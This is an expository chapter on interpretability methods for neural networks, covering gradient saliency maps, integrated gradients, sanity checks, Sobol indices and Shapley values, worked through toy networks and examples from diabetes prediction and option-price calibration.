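In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) slightly changed pixels of small photographs and measured how much this changed the overall size of the activations after each of the five blocks of an image network. The first block responded differently to red, green and blue, while the fourth responded similarly to all three, which fits the textbook account of layers. The sensitivities also became smaller with depth, from which Miao and Matveev infer that adding deeper layers may be ineffective.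 But rescaling the neurons could make the later sensitivities larger without changing the network's output, which weakens this inference. Miao and Matveev also say that few firm conclusions follow from the sensitivity maps.

A derivative also describes only the effect of small changes, while a neuron's activation often changes a lot. Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, set a layer's activations to random values and measured how many bits of information about them reached the next layer. For a single connection to a sigmoid neuron, the information was greatest at a weight of about 2.7. A much larger weight transmits less because the sigmoid levels off, as tanh does, so the largest weights aren't necessarily the most influential. But the measurement took 10 million random samples even for very small networks,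 and wider layers may need many more.

### Gradient maps for images

A photograph has thousands of inputs, so a list of sensitivities would be unreadable, but we can display them as a picture. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the derivative of a class score, such as the score for "dog", with respect to every pixel. For each pixel, they took the largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels and used it as the pixel's brightness in a saliency map.

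Bright pixels are those where a small change would affect the score most. Simonyan and colleagues expected them to lie on the object, and tested this in a competition to find objects in photographs. They used the brightest and darkest parts of each map as examples of object and background, and a separate program extended these regions to pixels of similar colour. With five guesses per image, the method failed on 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winner. The network's training data did not include the objects' locations, so the maps must contain information about where the objects are.

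However, knowing where an object is does not explain how the network recognised it. Like Garson's method, a saliency map uses absolute values, so it discards the direction of each effect. At the point (0.6, 0.2), the map would be (1, 1) for both A and B, although they respond in opposite ways to x2.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

An input can be responsible for an output that no longer responds to it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

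f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. A network that is very confident about a photograph could be in the same position, so that changing any one pixel hardly matters.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which average the derivatives along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x. For an image, the baseline is usually black. Input i receives the attribution

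IGi = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂xi at the point x′ + t(x − x′)] dt.

In practice, a program averages the derivatives at 20 to 300 points along the line. In the saturation example, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

The attributions always add up to the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline:

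IG1 + IG2 + … = F(x) − F(x′).

Network A's attributions for the change from (0, 0) to (0.6, 0.2) are 0.6 and 0.2, which add up to its output of 0.8. Network B's are 0.6 and −0.2, which add up to 0.4. Two networks that compute the same function always get the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues value this because an explanation shouldn't depend on which of several equivalent weight settings training finds.

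Attributions can have the correct total and still be misleading. Both of network A's derivatives are 1 along the first half of the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and −1 along the second, so each input gets an attribution of 0. The total is correct, since the output is 0 at both ends. But reading an attribution of 0 as "no effect" would be wrong, because switching off either input at (1, 1) would change the output to 1.

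The result also depends on the baseline. If we start from (1, 0) instead, x1 gets 0 and x2 gets −1, which shows that switching on x2 turned the output off. With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the photograph always gets 0, even if the network recognised the object by its dark outline.

The attributions also depend on the path. If we go from (0, 0) to (1, 1) by raising x1 first and then x2, x1 gets 1 and x2 gets −1. In the opposite order, x1 gets −1 and x2 gets 1. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Averaging over several paths, as Shapley values do, can also do this, but may divide the output differently.

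### Derivatives that change from point to point

The derivatives of a deep network can vary so quickly that a map of them looks like noise. The tent function folded ten times is an extreme case, with a slope that is always 1,024 or −1,024 and changes sign about every 0.001. The derivative at a point correctly predicts the effect of an input change much smaller than 0.001, but not of a change of 0.01. Trained networks are less extreme, but their slopes can still vary within a distance that matters in practice.

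A common remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the explanations for many slightly altered copies of the input. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give its formula as

Esmooth(x) = (1/N) · [E(x + g1) + E(x + g2) + … + E(x + gN)],

where E is any of these explanations, for example the list of derivatives, and each g is random noise with standard deviation σ. For the folded tent, the positive and negative slopes nearly cancel, and the average is close to 0. This is reasonable, because on a larger scale the output neither rises nor falls.

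The averaged map no longer describes the response to a very small change. At (0.6, 0.2) with σ = 0.2, network A's sensitivities fall from 1 to about 0.52, because about a quarter of the noisy copies lie beyond the line x1 + x2 = 1, where the slopes are −1. This is a correct average over a neighbourhood whose size the user chose. A map may therefore look clearer because σ is larger, so a fair comparison of maps should include the value of σ.

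### Maps that hardly change with random weights

An explanation of a network should change if we replace the network's learned weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by randomising the weights of image networks one layer after another, starting at the output, and comparing the new saliency maps with the originals. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared these networks' maps with those of normally trained networks.

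Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which measures sensitivity to the last convolutional layer instead of to the pixels, changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces much sharper pictures, hardly changed however many layers the team randomised. It modifies ordinary backpropagation by replacing negative values with zero whenever it passes back through a ReLU neuron.

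In network A at (0.9, 0.8), both hidden neurons are active, and the true sensitivity to each input is 1 − 2 = −1. Guided backpropagation replaces the −2 with 0 and gives 1 for both inputs, which has the wrong sign. It would also give 1 if the −2 were −1 or 0, although the network would then compute a different function.

After randomisation, the integrated gradients map still showed the bird in the photograph, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled. The map's rank correlation with the original fell to about zero almost at once for signed values but stayed high for absolute values. The method multiplies each derivative by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so the picture remains visible even if the derivatives are random. An edge detector, which uses no network, can also produce a convincing map.

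Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. A photograph of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so the maps for a trained and a random network might both highlight it even if the method worked perfectly. They therefore designed tasks in which a correct map should look different from a random network's. In one, each image combined photographs from two groups of objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the object from the first group determined the label. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but highlighted both objects for an untrained one.

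This shows that guided backpropagation sometimes depends on what the network has learned. But it doesn't correct the sign error in network A, and Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps from examples. They conclude more broadly that passing a randomisation test is too weak a requirement for choosing between methods. A map could change completely when the weights change and still be wrong both before and after.

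Later tests support the result for plain gradients. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, of the methods it tested, all those that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to random weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a newer kind of image network that is designed to produce its own maps. The maps changed a great deal, though less by one measure of similarity than by another. The paper concludes that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses, but the test cannot establish this.

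### Different explanations for the same output

Adebayo and colleagues cite work by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Kindermans and colleagues, who showed that people can manipulate saliency maps in unintended ways. In Network B, changing each input by only 0.01 can reverse the explanation without changing the output. At (0.50, 0.49), the output is 0.01 and the sensitivities are (1, −1). At (0.49, 0.50), the output is still 0.01, but the sensitivities are (−1, 1).

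Each explanation is correct at its own point, but presenting either as the general reason for the output is misleading. One remedy is to smooth the kink by replacing ReLU(z) with ln(1 + e^(10z))/10. The sensitivities then change only from (0.05, −0.05) to (−0.05, 0.05). But the smoothed network is a slightly different function, which gives 0.14 instead of 0 when the two inputs are equal.

Someone who controls the network can change its explanations without touching the inputs. Many classifiers turn scores S1, S2 and so on into probabilities with the formula

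probability of class c = e^(Sc) / (e^(S1) + e^(S2) + …).

Adding the same amount to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even if that amount depends on the input. Suppose S1 = x1 and S2 = x2. The sensitivities of the first score to x1 and x2 are (1, 0). Adding 5·x2 to both scores changes these sensitivities to (1, 5), so x2 now seems to be the main reason for class 1, although every prediction is the same. Simonyan and colleagues' maps can have this problem because they use the derivative of a single score. The difference S1 − S2 has sensitivities of (1, −1) in both cases, so using score differences or probabilities avoids the problem.

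### Changes that never happen in real data

A harder problem is that the data may not determine a model's sensitivities, even if nobody manipulates anything. Suppose a model receives readings from two thermometers that always agree. The functions x1 + x2, 2·x1 and 11·x1 − 9·x2 give the same prediction for every real pair of readings, but their sensitivities are (1, 1), (2, 0) and (11, −9). Each pair of sensitivities correctly describes how its function's output would change if one reading changed and the other didn't. Since that never happens, the data can't show which function is right, and the choice depends on the training method or a developer.

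In practice the two readings change together, and if both rise by 1 degree, the output of all three functions rises by 2. Data provide better support for a sensitivity along a direction in which real inputs vary, and this sensitivity can be the same for networks whose sensitivities to individual inputs differ widely.

For photographs, those directions are much harder to find. Neighbouring pixels usually change together, when an object moves or the light changes, but each derivative in a gradient measures the effect of changing one pixel value alone. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 input numbers. If the derivatives of a score have an average size of 0.1, changing every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score will increase it by about 3, as long as the first-order prediction holds. People might not notice this change, and it need not make the picture look more like the class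 being scored. Adversarial attacks use such changes to make networks misclassify images. Even though the derivative predicts the effect correctly, a map of it may have little to do with the visible differences between kinds of object.

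## How the output varies over the whole range of inputs

A derivative describes the response at one point, and averaging derivatives over many points can hide effects because positive and negative values cancel. Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs at once over their full ranges and measures how much each contributes to the variation in the output. Engineers use it on simulations of physical systems, but it works for any function, including a trained network.

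### Dividing up the variance

The best-known measures are the Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. They divide up the output's variance, which is its average squared distance from its mean. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, define the first-order index of input Xi as

Si = Var(E[Y | Xi]) / Var(Y).

Here E[Y | Xi] is the average output when Xi has a given value and the other inputs vary. The index is high if this average changes a lot with Xi. Two inputs can also have a joint effect that neither has alone, which the interaction index measures:

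Sij = Var(E[Y | Xi, Xj]) / Var(Y) − Si − Sj.

The total index covers everything that involves Xi, alone or with others. It is the share of the variance that remains, on average, when we know every input except Xi:

STi = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xi)] / Var(Y).

If the inputs are independent, the first-order and interaction indices, including those for three or more inputs, add up to 1. The input with the highest first-order index is then the one to measure more precisely to reduce the uncertainty in the output, and an input with a total index of 0 can be fixed at any value without affecting the output.

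For the "exactly one" task with four equally likely cases, the output is 1 half of the time, so its variance is 0.25. The average output is 0.5 whether x1 is on or off, and the same holds for x2. Both first-order indices are therefore 0, and the interaction index is 1. Someone who looked only at first-order indices would conclude that neither input matters, although each has a total index of 1.

The table also gives the indices for inputs spread evenly over the square from 0 to 1, where networks A and B have different outputs.

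| Inputs | Network | x1 alone | x2 alone | Interaction | Total for each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four on/off cases | A, B or any mixture | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole square | A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Whole square | B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Whole square | Half A, half B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On the square, network B computes the distance between x1 and x2. For a given x1, the average distance over all values of x2 is x1² − x1 + ½. Dividing the variance of this average, 1/180, by the variance of the output, 1/18, gives an index of 0.1 for x1.

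Network A has the same indices as network B because it is a mirror image of B. If we replace x2 with 1 − x2 in B and subtract the output from 1, we get A. The indices therefore can't distinguish the two networks, even though one gives 1 and the other gives 0 at (0.5, 0.5), and their local sensitivities to one of the inputs always have opposite signs.

Plotting the averages would show the difference between A and B. As x1 goes from 0 to 1, A's average output rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and falls back, while B's falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and rises again. The variance depends only on the size of these changes, not on their direction. In the equal mixture, the two curves cancel and leave only the interaction. The training data don't determine each network's share of the mixture, so they don't determine how much of the variance is due to interaction.

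### Estimating the indices

For most networks, we have to estimate the indices from random samples. One common procedure has four steps:

1. Draw N pairs of random points, a and b, and run the network on all of them.
2. For each input i, copy every a but replace its value of xi with the one from b, and run the network on the copies.
3. Compare each a with its copy, which differs only in xi. Half the average squared difference between their outputs, divided by the variance of the output, estimates the total index.
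4. Compare each b with the same copy, which shares only xi with it. The covariance of their outputs, divided by the variance, estimates the first-order index.

In the "exactly one" task, the new value of x1 differs from the old one half the time, and when it does, the output changes by 1. The average squared change in the output is therefore 0.5. Half of that is 0.25, which equals the output's variance, so the total index is 1, as before.

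With d inputs, this takes N(d + 2) runs of the network. For eight inputs and N = 1,000, that is 10,000 runs, which take very little time on a small network. With ordinary random points, the sampling error shrinks with the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

### A network for diagnosing diabetes

Miao and Matveev applied Sobol analysis to a small network that predicts from eight measurements whether a patient has diabetes. The network has ten hidden neurons and was correct for 82.5% of 200 test patients. They tried sample sizes from 128 to 65,536 and found that even for a network this small, the analysis needed a large sample to separate the inputs clearly. Glucose, body mass index and age had the largest first-order indices.

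They then tested the ranking by training new networks. A network given only glucose, body mass index, age and insulin was right about 80% of the time, while one given the other four measurements was right about 69% of the time. With 200 patients, the difference between 80% and the 82.5% reached with all eight inputs is well within the sampling error, so the four highest-ranked inputs seem to be nearly enough. The 69% is harder to judge without knowing how many of the test patients had diabetes, because a network that always answered "no" would be right about every patient who didn't have it.

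The analysis measures what influences the network's output, although Miao and Matveev say it identified three key factors that influence diabetes. The other inputs include the number of pregnancies, which tends to rise with age. If a network already uses age, its output may depend little on the number of pregnancies, even if that number is relevant to the disease.

They also calculated indices for the first hidden layer. Blood pressure and insulin had a very large influence on that layer but a weaker one on the output. This can happen because a hidden neuron that varies strongly with blood pressure has little effect on the output if its outgoing weight is small or another neuron cancels its effect.

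Miao and Matveev consider the method practically impossible for large image networks, because even their small colour images have 3,072 input numbers each. With N = 1,000, the procedure above would take about 3 million runs, which is a lot but feasible for a small network. There are also 4.7 million pairs of inputs that could interact. A more basic problem is that drawing every pixel value independently produces random noise, and a network's response to noise may have little relation to its response to photographs.

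A single summary number, such as the mean dimension, can be easier to obtain. The mean dimension is the average number of inputs involved in an effect, weighted by each effect's share of the variance. It equals the sum of the total indices when the inputs are independent. On the square, it is 1.8 for both A and B. Hahn (2022), in *Interpretability & Explainability of Black-Box Models*, estimated the mean dimension of several image networks from data. The mean dimension can show that one network combines its inputs more than another, but not which inputs it combines.

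### Dividing one output with Shapley values

Sobol indices describe variation over many inputs, but a person refused a loan wants to know about one output. Shapley values divide a single output among the inputs. They come from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members.

Let v(S) be the network's output when only the inputs in the set S have their actual values and the rest are "absent". We add the inputs one at a time and record how much each changes the output. The Shapley value of an input is its average change over all possible orders. With n inputs, this is

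φi = sum over sets S without i of [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where |S| is the number of inputs in S. Brigo lists four properties that together allow only this formula:

- The values add up to the difference between the actual output and the output with every input absent.
- An input that never changes the output gets 0.
- Two inputs that always make the same difference get the same value.
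- If a model is the sum of two others, its values are the sums of theirs.

In Brigo's example, a network predicts a 70% chance that a loan will go bad, compared with an average of 50%. The difference of 0.2 might consist of 0.13 for the customer's income, 0.06 for the purpose of the loan, 0.02 for the ratio of debt to income, and −0.01 for the channel. With only four inputs, one can try every set of inputs, but the number of sets doubles with each further input, so programs usually try only a sample of them.

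The Shapley formula doesn't define what it means for an input to be "absent". Suppose we treat absent inputs as 0 and explain the output of 1 for the input (1, 0). Adding x1 raises the output from 0 to 1 whether it is added before or after x2, while adding x2 changes nothing because its actual value is also 0. The Shapley values are therefore 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. Yet changing x2 to 1 would change the output from 1 to 0, so an input with a Shapley value of 0 can still determine the output.

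Other meanings of "absent" give other values for the same input.

| An absent input is | Network A: x1, x2 | Network B: x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Set to 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Drawn at random from the four cases | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Set to its average, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Brigo describes random draws and averages as equivalent, which is true for a linear model but not for networks in general, as the last two rows show. Using the average also gives A and B different Shapley values, even though they have the same output in all four real cases, because the calculation runs the networks on inputs such as (0.5, 0.5), where training did not determine the output.

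### When inputs are correlated

*Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) explains that when inputs depend on one another, there is no longer a unique way to split the variance into single and joint effects, so Sobol indices don't clearly identify where the variation comes from.

In the extreme case of two thermometers that always agree, each reading alone determines the output, so both first-order indices are 1, and they add up to 2. But once we know one reading, the other adds no information, so both total indices are 0. The indices are the same for x1 + x2, 2·x1 and 11·x1 − 9·x2.

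Shapley effects avoid the strange totals because they are never negative and always add up to 1. They come from Shapley's formula, with v(S) set to the share of the output's variance that the inputs in S explain. When the inputs are independent, each interaction is divided equally among the inputs involved, so each input of network A gets 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5.

For the thermometers, the result depends on whether we use the real readings or let the two vary independently.

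| Function | Real readings: x1, x2 | Independent readings: x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| 2·x1 | 50%, 50% | 100%, 0% |
| 11·x1 − 9·x2 | 50%, 50% | 60%, 40% |

With the real readings, half of the credit for the function 2·x1 goes to a thermometer it doesn't use. Iooss and Prieur report that two inputs have the same Shapley effect whenever each determines the other. The problem also occurs with weaker correlations. If the output is x1, and x2 has a linear correlation of 0.8 with x1, x2 alone explains 0.8² = 64% of the variance. Its Shapley effect is half of that, 32%, even though changing x2 would never change the output.

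Sampling the two readings independently assigns none of the output's variation to the unused thermometer, but it requires running the function on pairs of readings that never occur. For 11·x1 − 9·x2, the output's variance would be about 50 times what it is with real readings, so almost all the variation that the percentages describe is absent in practice.

Analysts can also treat correlated inputs as a group and calculate one index for the whole group. For the thermometers, this index is 1 for all three functions. Iooss and Prieur object that people sometimes need to know about individual inputs. They also describe a method with four indices per input, some of which include the effects of correlation and some of which exclude them. This separates the two kinds of influence but doesn't give a single ranking.

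*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, presents a proof that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose one well-fitting model computes 2·x1 and another computes 2·x2. A faithful ranking puts x1 first for one model and x2 first for the other. But a stable ranking has to be the same for both models, and a complete ranking has to put one input above the other. Reporting x1 and x2 as tied gives up completeness, which is reasonable if the question is which input helps to predict the output.

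Varying the readings independently is the right choice for someone who needs to know what happens if a thermometer breaks. The readings would then no longer agree, and combinations that never occurred in the data would occur. A fault of one degree in the second thermometer would have no effect on 2·x1 but would change 11·x1 − 9·x2 by 9.

### Option prices with a known structure

It is easier to judge an attribution if we already know which inputs ought to matter. Brigo, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretability in deep learning for finance*, therefore studied networks for the Heston model, a standard model of option prices. An option to buy is the right to buy an asset for a fixed price, the strike, on a fixed date, the maturity. Its value depends on how much the asset's price S fluctuates. In the Heston model, the variance v of these fluctuations also changes at random:

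dS = √v · S · dW1

dv = κ(θ − v) dt + σ√v · dW2.

The terms dW1 and dW2 are random shocks with correlation ρ. The variance starts at v0 and tends to return to its long-run level θ at speed κ, while σ sets how strongly it fluctuates. Calibration means finding the values of these five parameters that reproduce observed option prices, and it can be slow.

The team trained networks to do it in one step. They generated 10,000 sets of parameters and used the Heston model to calculate option prices for 8 maturities and 11 strikes. They expressed the prices as volatilities and trained each network to recover the five parameters from these 88 inputs. One network was fully connected, with 10,396 weights and biases, and the other was convolutional, with 19,825. On test data, the average error for v0 was 1.07% for the fully connected network and 6.47% for the convolutional one.

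The table compares what the team expected with the inputs that had the largest Shapley values on average, ignoring their signs.

| Parameter | Options expected to matter | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | Short maturities, strikes near the current price | As expected | Also longer maturities |
| ρ | Strikes far from the current price, mainly short maturities | As expected | As expected |
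| σ | Strikes far from the current price, mainly short maturities | As expected | Mainly strikes near the current price |
| θ | Long-term behaviour | As expected | As expected |

For κ, which affects how option volatilities change with maturity, both networks relied mostly on strikes far from the current price, at short and long maturities.

Brigo and colleagues also tried three methods they call local. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near one input, while DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) pass contributions back through the layers. The inputs that LIME rated most important showed no visible pattern and could change when the team ran it again. The team concluded that Shapley values, which they class as global, matched financial intuition better.

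The comparison wasn't quite fair to the local methods, because the team calculated Shapley values for each parameter separately but mostly combined all five parameters for the other methods. The expected patterns differ between parameters, so combining them would blur even a correct result. The label "global" is also questionable, because the team averaged the sizes of Shapley values for single predictions, just as they did with LIME's results.

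The expected patterns are a useful check on the Shapley values, but they don't determine what those values should be. Quite different parameters can produce similar option prices, so even a perfect calibration method could use the inputs in more than one way. The 88 volatilities also come from the same model and depend on one another, so replacing some of them with averages can create a combination that no Heston model would produce.

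Judging by the Shapley values, the convolutional network used longer-maturity options to estimate v0, although these should have been less relevant. This may explain why its estimates were worse. One could test this by training a network without those options.

### Why attributions can fail to predict behaviour

Brigo had doubted in 2019 that Shapley values let people predict how a model will respond. They can't support a statement such as "if I earned $500 more a year, my credit score would rise by 5 points". Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, made this doubt precise. They proved that many attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves near a given input. The proof has four main premises:

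1. The method is complete, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and some reference, such as the output at a baseline or the average output.
2. The method is linear, so if a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.
3. The inputs are continuous, and the reference depends on inputs outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
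4. The possible models include functions that behave one way in that neighbourhood and quite differently elsewhere.

Integrated gradients and the common form of SHAP both satisfy the first two premises. SHAP is a family of methods based on Shapley values, and its common form replaces absent inputs with independent draws from the data. Neural networks easily satisfy the fourth premise. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, because they aren't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues leave open the case of conditional SHAP, which draws absent inputs to fit those present.

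An example with one input shows why such methods can fail. Consider two models for x between 0 and 1:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 0.4).

The models f and g both output 0 at x = 0 and 0.6 at x = 0.6. With a baseline of 0, any complete method must therefore give x an attribution of 0.6 in both models. But if we raise x from 0.6 to 0.7, f rises to 0.7 and g falls to 0.5. We can't predict which will happen from the attribution, because it depends only on the outputs at 0 and 0.6.

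With several inputs, completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions. Linearity allows us to consider separately the part of a model that depends on one input, so the same construction works for that input. For any attribution, two models can then have that same attribution but different answers to a yes-or-no question.

In the worst case, a rule such as "if the attribution is positive, raising the input will raise the output" is no better than guessing. Its accuracy when raising the input does raise the output, plus its accuracy when it doesn't, is at most 100%. Someone who ignores the model and randomly answers "yes, it will rise" 70% of the time also reaches 100%, because they are right in 70% of the first kind of case and 30% of the second.

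This describes the worst case and need not hold for every network. If we knew that a model was a straight line, we could predict which way the output would move from the sign of the attribution and the direction from the baseline. Networks trained on real data may often be regular enough for such a rule to work. But we can't tell from the attribution alone whether a particular network is, so we would have to test the rule on that network.

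The attributions are still correct despite the theorem. In both f and g, 0.6 is the difference between the output and the baseline output. The mistake is to use that value to predict how the output would change if the input changed further.

### Testing the question directly

If we can run the network, we can often answer such a question without an attribution. To find out whether raising x from 0.6 to 0.7 raises the output, we only need to run the network twice. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question first, and point out that simple repeated runs can then outperform more complicated attribution methods.

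Broader questions take more runs of the network. For example, to estimate the share of customers whose predicted risk falls when their income rises by $500, we could make that change for 1,000 randomly chosen customers and count how many of the predictions fall. The standard error would be at most 1.6 percentage points, however complicated the network is.

When one input is changed, the person running the test has to specify what happens to the others. In Brigo's loan example, the inputs include both income and the ratio of debt to income. For a customer who earns $70,000 and has a ratio of 0.18, raising the income by 10% would lower the ratio to about 0.164 if the debt stayed the same. Raising the income but keeping the ratio at 0.18 would describe a customer whose debt had also grown. Correlated inputs are still a problem in a direct test, but the tester chooses the combination of input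 values explicitly.

Questions about whether something ever happens are harder to answer. If a network fails on 1% of the inputs in some range, 300 random tests have about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. If it fails on one input in a million, we need about 3 million tests for the same chance. No finite number of random tests can establish that there are no failures, unless we also know something about the function, such as a limit on how steep it can be.

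### Different mechanisms, same sensitivities

Even if we knew every output, we might not know the mechanism. Network A and its rewritten version A′ have different hidden neurons but the same output for all non-negative inputs. Any measure that we calculate only from those outputs, such as derivatives, Sobol indices or Shapley values, is therefore the same for both networks.

Functionally equivalent networks can differ much more than this and still have the same sensitivities. For example, ten small layers or one very wide layer can produce the line folded ten times.

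We can still learn something about the mechanism from the outputs if we know the network's design. Rolnick and Körding's method recovers weights from the exact positions of the creases in the output, whereas sensitivity indices summarise the whole function in a few numbers. Networks A and B have the same Sobol indices on the square even though they compute different functions.

Measures that use the weights or activations can distinguish equivalent networks, but the differences aren't always meaningful. For example, Garson's method gives different percentages when we merely rescale a neuron.

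Whether the mechanism matters depends on what people want to do with the network. Someone who wants to drop unnecessary medical measurements can retrain the network without them and compare the accuracy, as Miao and Matveev did. A bank that calibrates the Heston model with a network can check every calibration by putting the five estimated parameters back into the model and seeing whether they reproduce the 88 volatilities, so it doesn't need to know how the network found the parameters.

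Knowing how a network's output varies over the tested range is less helpful when the network will receive inputs outside that range. For example, A and A′ agree on the whole square but can differ when an input is negative. Knowing their hidden neurons would let us predict this without running the networks on negative inputs. The mechanism also matters when repairing one part of a network, because the same change to a neuron can have different effects in two equivalent networks.

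It can matter within the tested range too, if the network behaves unusually in rare cases. Suppose a network computes the same function as A except in a region containing one in a million inputs, where its output is wrong by 1. The region would contribute less than 0.01% of the variance, so it would hardly affect the Sobol indices even if we calculated them exactly. A random sample of 65,536 points would miss the region about 94% of the time. Someone who examined the weights might find the neurons that respond to it, but they would first have to recognise what those neurons do.
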